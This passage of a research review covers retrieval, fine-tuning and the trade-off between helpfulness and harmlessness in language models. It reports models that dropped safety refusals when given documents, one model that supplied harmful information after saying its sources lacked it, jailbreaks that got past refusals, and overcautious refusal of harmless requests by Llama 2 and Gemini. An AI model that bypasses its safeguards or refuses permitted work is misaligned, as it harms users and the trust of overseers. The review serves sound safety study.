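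An and colleagues looked at examples to see how this could happen. Sometimes a model used harmless material for a harmful purpose. One used a document about countering climate change denial to write a misleading speech supporting denial. In other cases the model added dangerous details it had learned in training, although it had been told to use only the documents. They suspected that safety training had taught the models to refuse a harmful question asked on its own, but not the same question when it came with documents to summarise.

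One weakness of the comparison is that the instructions changed along with the documents. Models given documents were told to answer from them, and that instruction might make any model more compliant. Telling the models to use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference, but a fairer test would word the request the same way with or without documents. The classifier may also have made mistakes, particularly when judging documents, because Meta had trained it mainly on chatbots' answers.

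Google's Gemma model appeared to be an exception, because documents made its answers slightly safer overall. But it also declined 22% of harmless questions it had documents for, while the other models declined less than 5%. It was probably bad at finding answers in documents, whether harmful or not.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured both accuracy and refusals in models that could decide when to search Wikipedia or the web. Access to Wikipedia made a small Llama model more truthful but less harmless. Its score on factual questions rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5, while its refusals on two tests of harmful requests fell from 98% to 86% and from 82% to 65%.

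They also report that models with search often behaved less safely than "uncensored" models, which other people have altered to stop them from refusing. Their refusal figures support this only for bias. On one bias test, the Llama model refused 50% of requests when it could search Wikipedia, while its uncensored version without search refused 74%. But on both tests of harmful requests, every uncensored model refused less often than the ordinary model with search.

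Safety instructions in the prompt can restore some of the refusals lost when a model searches, but not reliably. Yu and colleagues conclude that such instructions fail to prevent the problem, which is also too strong. When they told the Llama model to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards, its refusals with Wikipedia rose from 86% to 97% on one test of harmful requests, almost the level without search, and from 65% to 75% on the other. The instructions also raised refusals in the three other open models with Wikipedia, by 4 to 16 percentage points, but GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 85% to 76% on the first test.

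### Which documents matter

These studies did not show whether the trouble came from dangerous information, from documents on a dangerous subject, or simply from a longer input. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the three by asking five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same subject that didn't, and with random articles on subjects such as gardens. Three automatic judges checked each reply, which counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it.

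All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. Random articles made every model safer than no documents did, so a longer input alone doesn't weaken a model's safety training. When the articles covered the subject but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Microsoft's Phi was slightly less safe, and only Alibaba's Qwen was much less safe. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from its own weights.

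This only partly confirms what An and colleagues found. Harmless documents can make a model less safe, but that seems to depend on the model. The two studies used different models, questions and judges, any of which could explain the disagreement. Some of the documents An and colleagues counted as harmless may also have contained more useful information than their classifiers detected.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also showed why counting refusals can be misleading. Without documents, Phi refused to help with a harmful question. With random articles, it replied that the documents didn't mention the subject. Both replies are harmless, but the second suggests the model might have answered if it had found the right page. A company that tests its assistant on a poor collection of documents could mistake failed searches for refusals on safety grounds.

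The study tested only small models, had each answer the questions once, and didn't include the filters a commercial product would have. Its judges agreed with each other only moderately. Still, two studies had similar results on this point, so a company shouldn't assume that a model that refuses harmful questions without search will also refuse them with it.

### What a better test would measure

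Retrieval gives a model facts that are too new or too rare for it to have learned, and it lets readers check where a claim came from. It doesn't ensure that the source is right, that the model reads it correctly, or that the model reports when it has found nothing. Researchers could separate these failures by giving the same model a correct document, a false one, an irrelevant one and none, then scoring whether its answers are true. Scoring them with Kalai and colleagues' confidence thresholds would also show whether the model declines to answer when its search has failed.

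The main disagreement on safety is about why models become less safe with retrieval. Yu and colleagues call the loss structural, which suggests that it will persist however companies train their models. If An and colleagues are right that safety training left out questions with documents, adding such examples should fix most of the problem. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, with documents attached for only one of them, and test both with documents that neither had seen. They would also need to include harmless questions on sensitive subjects, since a copy that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

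The companies are in the best position to run this experiment because they have the training data and the finished products. Their terms of service also limit what outsiders can test. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their study because asking the questions would have broken those terms, and they didn't want to be banned.

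## How developers were told to choose among the three methods

Most companies that use language models pay for access to one that is already trained, or download one, and then have to adapt it to a particular job, such as answering customers' questions about refunds. From 2023, OpenAI and other developers presented prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning to these companies as one set of options, with advice on which to try and when.

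### Two activities with one name

When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, it was doing alignment training. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4o starts with a model that has already had alignment training and trains it further on examples of the company's own task, such as sorting support emails into categories.

People confuse customers' fine-tuning with the training that companies use to align their models, partly because both use the same methods. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for customers, offers supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning in which a grader scores a reasoning model's answers. OpenAI also adds to the confusion by calling the model that a customer starts from a "base model", even though it is a finished assistant. But the scale is very different. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons to align Llama 2-Chat, while OpenAI advised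 customers to begin with about 50 examples.

The confusion leads to bad inferences. If a company finds that a good prompt sorts its emails as well as fine-tuning does, the result doesn't show whether alignment training is necessary, because the model treats the prompt as an instruction largely thanks to that training. A customer's fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily make a model better behaved, and it can weaken the model's earlier safety training.

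### From a ladder to two axes

Many guides advised developers to start by writing a better prompt, add retrieval if that wasn't enough, and fine-tune only if both failed. These steps go from least to most effort. A developer can change a prompt in minutes, but retrieval needs a searchable collection of documents, and fine-tuning needs a set of examples and a training run. Mistral, a French AI company, also recommends starting with prompts for this reason, although it claims that fine-tuning works "significantly better".

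Colin Jarvis and John Allard of OpenAI criticised the ladder at DevDay, the company's first developer conference, in November 2023. They said that retrieval and fine-tuning solve different problems, so a developer may need either one without the other (transcript in Trancy's *A Survey of Techniques for Maximizing LLM Performance*). They replaced the ladder with two axes: what the model needs to know, which retrieval can supply, and how it needs to act, which fine-tuning can change. They still recommended starting with prompting because it does some of both.

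For example, if a science museum's assistant for children doesn't know which moon rocks are on display this week, the museum should let it search the current catalogue. If the assistant has the right facts but explains them in the catalogue's wording, the museum should put a few good explanations in the prompt, and fine-tune on a larger set if the problem persists.

Jarvis compared the methods to taking an exam. The prompt contains the instructions, fine-tuning is studying beforehand, and retrieval is being allowed to bring the book. Without studying, a student may not know how to use the book, and even after studying may still need to look up a figure.

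One of OpenAI's customers had a system that chose between two collections of documents to answer questions. At first, its accuracy was 45%. About 20 rounds of changes, such as splitting the documents into passages of different sizes, raised it to 65%. Reordering the search results and classifying each question by subject raised it to 85%. The team then reached 98% by improving the prompt, letting the model query a database for figures, and splitting compound questions into separate searches. They never fine-tuned the language model, because every failure came from missing or irrelevant documents.

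Canva, a design company, had the opposite problem. It wanted a model to turn a request such as "a red gradient with a profile photo" into a structured set of design guidelines. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave sensible answers that expert designers often found irrelevant. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did much better than GPT-4. Allard said this was because the models already had the knowledge and only needed to learn the form of the answer.

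Fine-tuning can also succeed in teaching a model the wrong behaviour. *8th November 2023* (Willison, 2023) describes how Ross Lazerowitz spent $83.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 140,000 of his own messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. When he asked the model for a 500-word blog post, it replied that it would work on that in the morning. Allard pointed out that the training had succeeded, since the model now wrote the way people write on Slack. He suggested trying 100 or 200 messages first, which would have exposed the problem sooner.

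The two-axis scheme only helps if developers can tell what kind of failure they have. Jarvis recommended Ragas, a free set of tests that gives a retrieval system four scores. Two measure whether the documents support the answer's claims and whether the answer addresses the question. The other two measure how much of what the search returned was useful and whether it found everything the answer required. If that last score is low, better instructions to the model are unlikely to help.

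OpenAI chose these cases, and outsiders can't check the percentages because the speakers didn't describe the tests behind them. But the speakers recommended the cheaper method even though Allard worked on the fine-tuning product, which makes their advice more believable.

### Correcting Icelandic

OpenAI later set out the same scheme in a written guide, *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, with an example that applies all three methods to one task. The model has to correct any errors in an Icelandic sentence with as few changes as possible. The sentences come from a published collection of errors and corrections.

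OpenAI scored the results with BLEU, a measure that compares the words in an output with those in a reference answer:

BLEU = 100 · BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference.

| Method | BLEU |
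|---|---|
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 62 |
| GPT-4 with three examples in the prompt | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 78 |
| GPT-4 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 87 |
| The same fine-tuned GPT-4, with retrieved examples | 83 |

Putting three examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score on an Icelandic task by 8 points. OpenAI concluded that the model was already proficient enough in Icelandic and that more examples should help by showing it how to do the task. Fine-tuning GPT-4 on 1,000 examples raised its score by another 17 points. Even the older GPT-3.5, once fine-tuned, outscored GPT-4 prompted with three examples.

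Then OpenAI embedded another 1,000 corrections and had the system add relevant ones to the fine-tuned model's prompt. The score fell by 4 points. OpenAI said this was because the model had already learned the task, so the additional text was just noise.

The scores are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't report what a model would score by leaving every sentence unchanged. One test sentence, about beads and women's jewellery, has a single misspelling, "brjótsti" for "brjósti". If a model returned it unchanged, and the full stop counts as a word, 9 of 10 single words would match the reference, along with 7 of 9 pairs, 6 of 8 triples and 5 of 7 sequences of four. The BLEU score would be 78, as high as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored on the whole test, with the error still there. Other sentences need more changes, but some of the improvement may still come from models learning to leave correct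 words alone rather than finding more errors, though that would also be a change in behaviour, as OpenAI argued.

Some of the reference corrections also add information that nobody could infer from the original sentence. In one example in the prompt, the original says that the founders are many, and the correction says that the founders of the secret order are many. A model can learn the patterns in such corrections without getting better at Icelandic.

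The drop after retrieval may also have come from how the model was fine-tuned. OpenAI advises developers who combine fine-tuning with retrieval to include retrieved text in the training examples, so that the model learns how to use it. The training example in the guide contains no retrieved corrections, so the fine-tuned model was probably seeing them for the first time in the test. OpenAI also didn't report how GPT-4 would have done with retrieved corrections and no fine-tuning, which a developer would need to know to choose between the two methods.

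This is a single case from a company that sells the models. It covers one language, uses one measure and gives no margin of error. The system also retrieved worked examples, whereas most developers use retrieval to look up facts. At DevDay, a similar combination had done well on Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries. Accuracy was 69% with a simple prompt and 83.5% with a fine-tuned GPT-4 that also received retrieved examples.

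### How accurate is accurate enough?

OpenAI also told customers to decide how much accuracy they needed before they chose a more complicated method. In its example, a company uses a model to answer support requests. Each case that the model resolves saves $20. Each failure usually means passing the customer to a member of staff, at a cost of $40, but 5% of failures lose the customer, at a cost of $1,000. With accuracy a, the company breaks even when

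20a = (1 − a) · (0.95 · 40 + 0.05 · 1,000)

The average failure costs $88, so a = 88/108, or about 81.5%. A company that has reached 90% with a prompt might sensibly stop there.

This is a much narrower goal than making an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. A wrong answer counts only if it costs the company money, so the calculation leaves out wrong answers that customers believe and never complain about. OpenAI did recommend keeping a person in charge where mistakes are very expensive, such as in fraud cases.

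### What Google and Meta advised

In its documentation for Vertex AI, the cloud service through which businesses use Gemini, Google recommended finding the best prompt first and then fine-tuning, if necessary, to improve performance or fix recurring errors. Google sold retrieval as a separate feature called grounding, which connected Gemini to Google Search or to a company's own documents. This fits Google's older view that factual claims need sources.

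Meta agreed with OpenAI that retrieval and fine-tuning can complement each other. For that reason, Meta's *To fine-tune or not to fine-tune* (2024) calls the common advice to try retrieval first and fine-tune if the results are poor too simplistic. It recommends fine-tuning for tone, format and specialised subjects, and retrieval for information that changes often. Meta's users can keep a model they have fine-tuned, while OpenAI's customers can use one only for as long as OpenAI runs it.

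### Teaching a model new facts

Allard had told developers that fine-tuning was a poor way to add knowledge. A month later, in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft tested this claim on three models with 7 billion weights each. They collected Wikipedia text about events from August to November 2023, after the models' training had ended, and used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about it. They let one copy of each model retrieve passages from the text and trained another further to predict the text's next token.

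Mistral-7B answered 48.1% of the questions correctly without help. Retrieval raised this to 87.5%, while training on the text raised it only to 50.4%. The researchers then had GPT-4 paraphrase each passage ten times, and training on all the versions raised accuracy to 58.8%. Evidently, a model needs to be trained on several wordings of a fact before it can use that fact in an answer. The model trained on the paraphrases scored 83.0% when it was also given retrieved passages, slightly worse than retrieval alone, as in OpenAI's Icelandic example.

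The test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 had written every question from a passage that the search could find. The researchers also fine-tuned models only on plain text, whereas customers usually train a model on questions paired with answers.

*RAG vs Fine-tuning* (Balaguer, Benara and colleagues, 2024), also from Microsoft, is a case study on farming, where good advice depends on local soil, climate and rules that a general model may have learned little about. The researchers extracted text from agricultural documents, generated question-answer pairs from it, and fine-tuned models on those pairs. They then used GPT-4 to grade the results. Without either method, GPT-4 got 75% of its answers right. This rose to 80% with retrieval, 81% with fine-tuning, and 86% with both.

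In one experiment, fine-tuning also helped a model use information from other regions to answer a question about a particular place. The similarity between its answers and the reference answers rose from 47% to 72%. It is harder for retrieval to do this because it depends on finding a passage that fits the question. But language models wrote the questions and judged the answers, so differences of five or six points could depend on how the models did the writing and judging.

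The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Ovadia and colleagues asked small models about recent events, which nobody can infer from older knowledge. Balaguer and colleagues asked a far more capable model about farming, which it already partly understood, and trained it on the form of answer they wanted. Fine-tuning may have helped it apply what it knew. Retrieval improved the original model in both studies, so it is the safer choice for a company that only needs to supply facts. However, the farming study is a good reason not to rule out fine-tuning for specialised work.

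Both studies used models from 2023, and newer models accept much longer inputs, so a developer can sometimes skip the search and put whole documents in the prompt. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, compared the two approaches using Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Full documents gave better answers on average, but retrieval cost much less, and the two approaches produced the same answer to most questions. The researchers therefore gave the model the retrieved passages first, and the full text only if the model flagged those passages as insufficient. This kept most of the accuracy at a lower cost.

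OpenAI warned developers that a model can overlook information in the middle of a very long prompt. Jarvis had seen customers add 50 passages, hoping one would be right, and get worse answers as a result.

### OpenAI ends self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 to customers in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. When it added fine-tuning for GPT-4o a year after the first launch, it called this one of the features developers had requested most.

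On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was winding down the service. The table's dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, except the last, which Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reported from a later notice.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Customers who haven't used a fine-tuned model for 60 days can no longer train one |
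| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stop working |
| 6 January 2027 | No customer can start a new training job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions stop working, including fine-tuned ones |

OpenAI promised that customers could keep using their fine-tuned models until it retired the underlying models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that gave customers little more than a week after the last training jobs. Digital Matters pointed out that OpenAI gave three months' notice of the retirement, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, planned a later retirement. In a notice published before OpenAI's announcement, it said it would keep fine-tuned GPT-4o models running until 31 March 2027.

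The public notice gives no reason for the closure. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI said prompting was now cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

That is plausible, since many customers had fine-tuned models to get a consistent format. But OpenAI's own decisions probably reduced demand too. The newest models it listed for fine-tuning dated from April 2025. By May 2026, customers were choosing between fine-tuning a year-old model and prompting a new one, and many would pick the new one even if fine-tuning still worked well. A fair comparison of the two methods would have required OpenAI to let customers fine-tune GPT-5.5.

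Some customers still had a use for fine-tuning. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates fictional characters wrote that "a prompt and RAG isn't enough" for a consistent personality. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another customer suspected, without offering evidence, that OpenAI wanted to save money.

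Sawers also reported the view of Laurie Voss, who works for a company that makes tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss thought that a few specialised companies, such as the makers of the programming assistants Cursor and Devin, were training models more than ever, while everyone else was improving the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells products for working on the harness, so readers have reason to discount the article's praise for that approach somewhat.

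A company that relies on prompts still depends on the developer's schedule for retiring models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reported that from 1 December Google would automatically redirect requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer models. A company's prompt would keep working, but a different model would answer it, so the company would have to retest it.

Google hadn't followed OpenAI by then, at least for businesses. According to Sawers, Vertex AI still offered fine-tuning of Gemini in May 2026. Google had already dropped fine-tuning from the simpler Gemini API in May 2025, when it retired the last model there that supported it.

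Meta can't withdraw the option for models whose weights it has published. Outsiders can also fine-tune these models cheaply with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and d columns, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

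None of this shows that alignment training has become unnecessary. OpenAI closed a service for customers but kept training its own models, which is probably one reason GPT-5.5 follows prompts so well. Customers may need less fine-tuning because developers are doing more of it. The programmer Breunig (2026) even complained in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* that the large developers were training their models too closely around a few uses and their own harnesses, which made the models harder to use in other harnesses.

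## When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests may lead it to refuse some harmless ones too. Researchers disagree about how much usefulness a developer has to give up for safety. It is also unclear how long the effects of safety training last once other people start changing the model.

### Training on two kinds of judgement

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured the conflict in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to hold two kinds of conversation with a model. In one, they asked for help with any task involving text, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one. The researchers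 mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time. About 20 people produced some 80% of the data.

The researchers then trained preference models, their name for reward models, on different mixtures of the two kinds of data. A model trained on only one kind did much worse on the other than the 50% expected by chance. For example, a model that has learned only to reward helpfulness will tend to prefer the more detailed plan for the robbery, which is the wrong choice when the aim is to avoid harm.

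Preference models trained on both kinds could learn both lessons, and larger ones did so more easily. In one experiment, the researchers gave harmlessness a weight λ in the loss:

loss = loss_helpful + λ · loss_harmless

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million weights, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can apply a different standard to each. The conflict also seemed fairly specific to these two goals, since training large preference models to also judge summaries didn't make them worse at judging helpfulness and harmlessness.

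Training assistants with these scores proved harder. Early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a harmful request, and a model can learn to give it without learning much else. The data made this worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the conversations showed the model what to avoid but never showed it a good response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", who explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

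The effect on general ability also depended on model size. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness made small models worse on standard tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better on questions asked without worked examples. Anthropic called this improvement an "alignment bonus", in contrast to the "alignment tax" OpenAI had found in InstructGPT. The bonus was modest, and in programming, a base model with a good prompt did slightly better than the trained one. Nearly all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-weight models, which may have favoured models of that size.

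A later study found a similar pattern in other developers' models. Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025), in *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*, tested 70 models on 509 harmful programming requests, such as requests for malware. Larger models tended to be more helpful and less likely to provide harmful information. But the researchers discarded requests that could also have a legitimate purpose, where the two goals are hardest to reconcile.

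### Refusing harmless questions

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures it with 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones. They include figures of speech, questions about video games and history, and requests for the private details of fictional characters. The researchers then changed the questions slightly to produce 200 unsafe ones. For example, killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) became killing a person. The unsafe questions identify models that do well on the safe ones only because they answer everything.

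The researchers read every reply themselves. They counted a reply as a partial refusal if it contained both a refusal and an answer. For example, one Llama 2 reply contained a refusal to promote harmful activities, followed by suggestions for killing time at an airport.

| Model | Safe questions: full refusal | Safe questions: partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full refusal | Unsafe questions: partial refusal |
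|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, with Meta's system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

A safety prompt made Mistral's model refuse more safe questions as well as more unsafe ones, which fits a simple trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4's results don't fit one, because it refused almost as many unsafe questions as Llama 2 did with Meta's system prompt, but only about a sixth as many safe ones. Most of Llama 2's extra refusals therefore made it almost no safer, at least on this test. Removing Meta's prompt cut full refusals of safe questions from 38% to 14%, and Llama 2 still didn't fully answer any of the unsafe questions. Meta dropped the prompt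 after criticism in an early version of the paper and elsewhere.

Röttger and colleagues blamed the refusals on lexical overfitting, which means reacting to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole question. If "kill" appears mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, a model can do well by refusing every request that contains the word. Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, even though its reply showed it had recognised the game. GPT-4 had a narrower version of the problem. It explained that Garfield, a cartoon cat, has no immigration status, but refused about half of the questions about fictional characters' private details.

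The Llama 2 model was ten times the size of Mistral's, so size alone didn't prevent over-refusal. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because a large model can learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones only if its training data shows the difference, for example through pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. Meta hadn't published its safety data, so the researchers couldn't check their explanation.

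XSTest consists of short English questions written to mislead a model, so its percentages don't measure how often models needlessly refuse ordinary users' requests. The researchers also thought some over-refusal could be worth accepting. If a model answers any violent request set in a video game, people can get around its safety training just by mentioning a game.

### Google's image generator

Over-refusal was one of two faults that led Google to withdraw the Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024, about three weeks after its launch. Critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke" because the app misrepresented the race of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). In one widely shared example, a request for a German soldier from 1943 produced people of several races in uniform.

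Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of someone walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as one for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

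Both faults resemble what XSTest found in chatbots, since the model applied a sensible rule where it didn't fit. The inaccurate pictures also show a conflict between harmlessness and honesty, because an attempt to avoid one social harm led the model to misrepresent the past. Raghavan gave no figures and didn't explain how the tuning worked, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fault came from the model's weights or from instructions that Google added to users' requests. Google first responded by stopping the app from generating any pictures of people, including harmless ones.

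### Rewarding the safest useful answer

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argued that refusal training focused too much on what the user seemed to intend and too little on what the answer contained. They asked OpenAI's o3 model a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, and it answered in full. When they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording, o3 refused. A malicious person could therefore get an answer by making the question sound innocent, and an innocent person could be refused because of how they phrased theirs.

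Some questions are dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who might be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives. A model trained only to answer or refuse has to treat all three alike. With a "safe completion", the model gives as much help as it safely can. In this example, GPT-5 withheld the technical figures, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for a supplier.

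The method builds on deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies. The fine-tuning examples now show three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how safe the answer is, s, and another scores how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

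r = h · s

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question, and take some invented scores. Full instructions might be very helpful but seriously unsafe, with h = 0.95 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance with some useful alternatives might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours that answer. Under Meta's rule for Llama 2, if the prompt had a safety tag, helpfulness would not have counted towards the reward, so the bare refusal could have scored as well as the guidance.

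Yuan and colleagues described the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy, but multiplying the scores doesn't guarantee that. An answer with a minor violation (s = 0.8) and a helpfulness score of 0.9 would get 0.72, more than the perfectly safe guidance. The formula is much better at ruling out severe violations than borderline ones.

OpenAI also changed the policy that defines a safe answer. Its models had refused anything that came too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make it materially easier to cause harm. The model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for instance, but not a practical guide. Intent still matters when it is obvious. If users say they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

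The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An automatic grader rated the safe-completion version safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where their average helpfulness score was more than 1 point higher on a scale from 1 to 4.

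Much of that last gain comes from how the scale awards points. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information 2, and a response with concrete alternatives 3. A model trained to add alternatives to its refusals would therefore score higher almost automatically, even if few malicious users wanted the alternatives.

The human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer in 30%. The new training therefore made the model more useful without an apparent loss of safety.

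OpenAI also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, some of them benign, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new training. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues thought these extra failures were probably mild. Some loss of this kind isn't surprising, since a model that tries to offer something useful has more opportunities to say too much than one that simply refuses.

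OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, but other researchers have taken up the same general idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the line between requests a model should answer and those it should refuse, and tries to make the refusals more constructive. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, trained separate modules for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty and let the model combine them according to the input. They reported gains on all three, though only in small open models. They also averaged the three scores, which can hide a loss on one of them.

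### Safety training that wears off

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safety training. The effect was smaller than with harmful data, but it matters because many more companies fine-tune models for innocent reasons. A retailer that trains a model on polite emails about refunds might also make it more willing to answer dangerous questions.

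One likely reason is that the retailer's examples include no requests that the model should refuse. Training adjusts the weights to produce better emails, and the loss does not penalise changes to weights that the refusals depend on.

Developers' safeguards could restrict what a model did in use, but they didn't cover changes customers made to the model. Even if a model's original safety training is excellent, its safety test results may no longer apply after fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the safety tests as well as check that the model does its new job. OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning will reduce this risk for its own models, but anyone can still fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

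Some developers weaken a model's safety on purpose. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that certain fine-tuned models handled harmful programming requests significantly worse than the models they were based on, and attributed this to design choices by the developers who fine-tuned them. A poor score on a safety test can't show whether the developer intended the change or didn't notice it.

### Did ChatGPT get worse?

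A model's behaviour can also change for people who never fine-tune it, when the developer updates it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The changes they called "drift" happened because OpenAI had released new versions, without explaining how each one would behave.

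GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of 100 sensitive questions that a model isn't supposed to answer directly in March, and 5% in June. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8% without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak worked on it almost every time in both months. GPT-4 had become safer by this measure, but its refusals included less explanation. In one example, it gave a paragraph of reasons in March and only a brief apology in June. Its response rate on opinion surveys also fell from 97.6% to 22.1%.

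The arithmetic result attracted the most attention. In the study's first version, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was good at telling primes from composites.

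Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. In the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to 4, because it had stopped working through the problem step by step. The March score suggests that GPT-4 could do the task then, but the test can't rule out a simpler method. About two thirds of the composite numbers in the range they used are even or end in 5, so a program that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. GPT-4 may not have worked that way, since its written steps were mostly sound in the eight cases that the researchers inspected.

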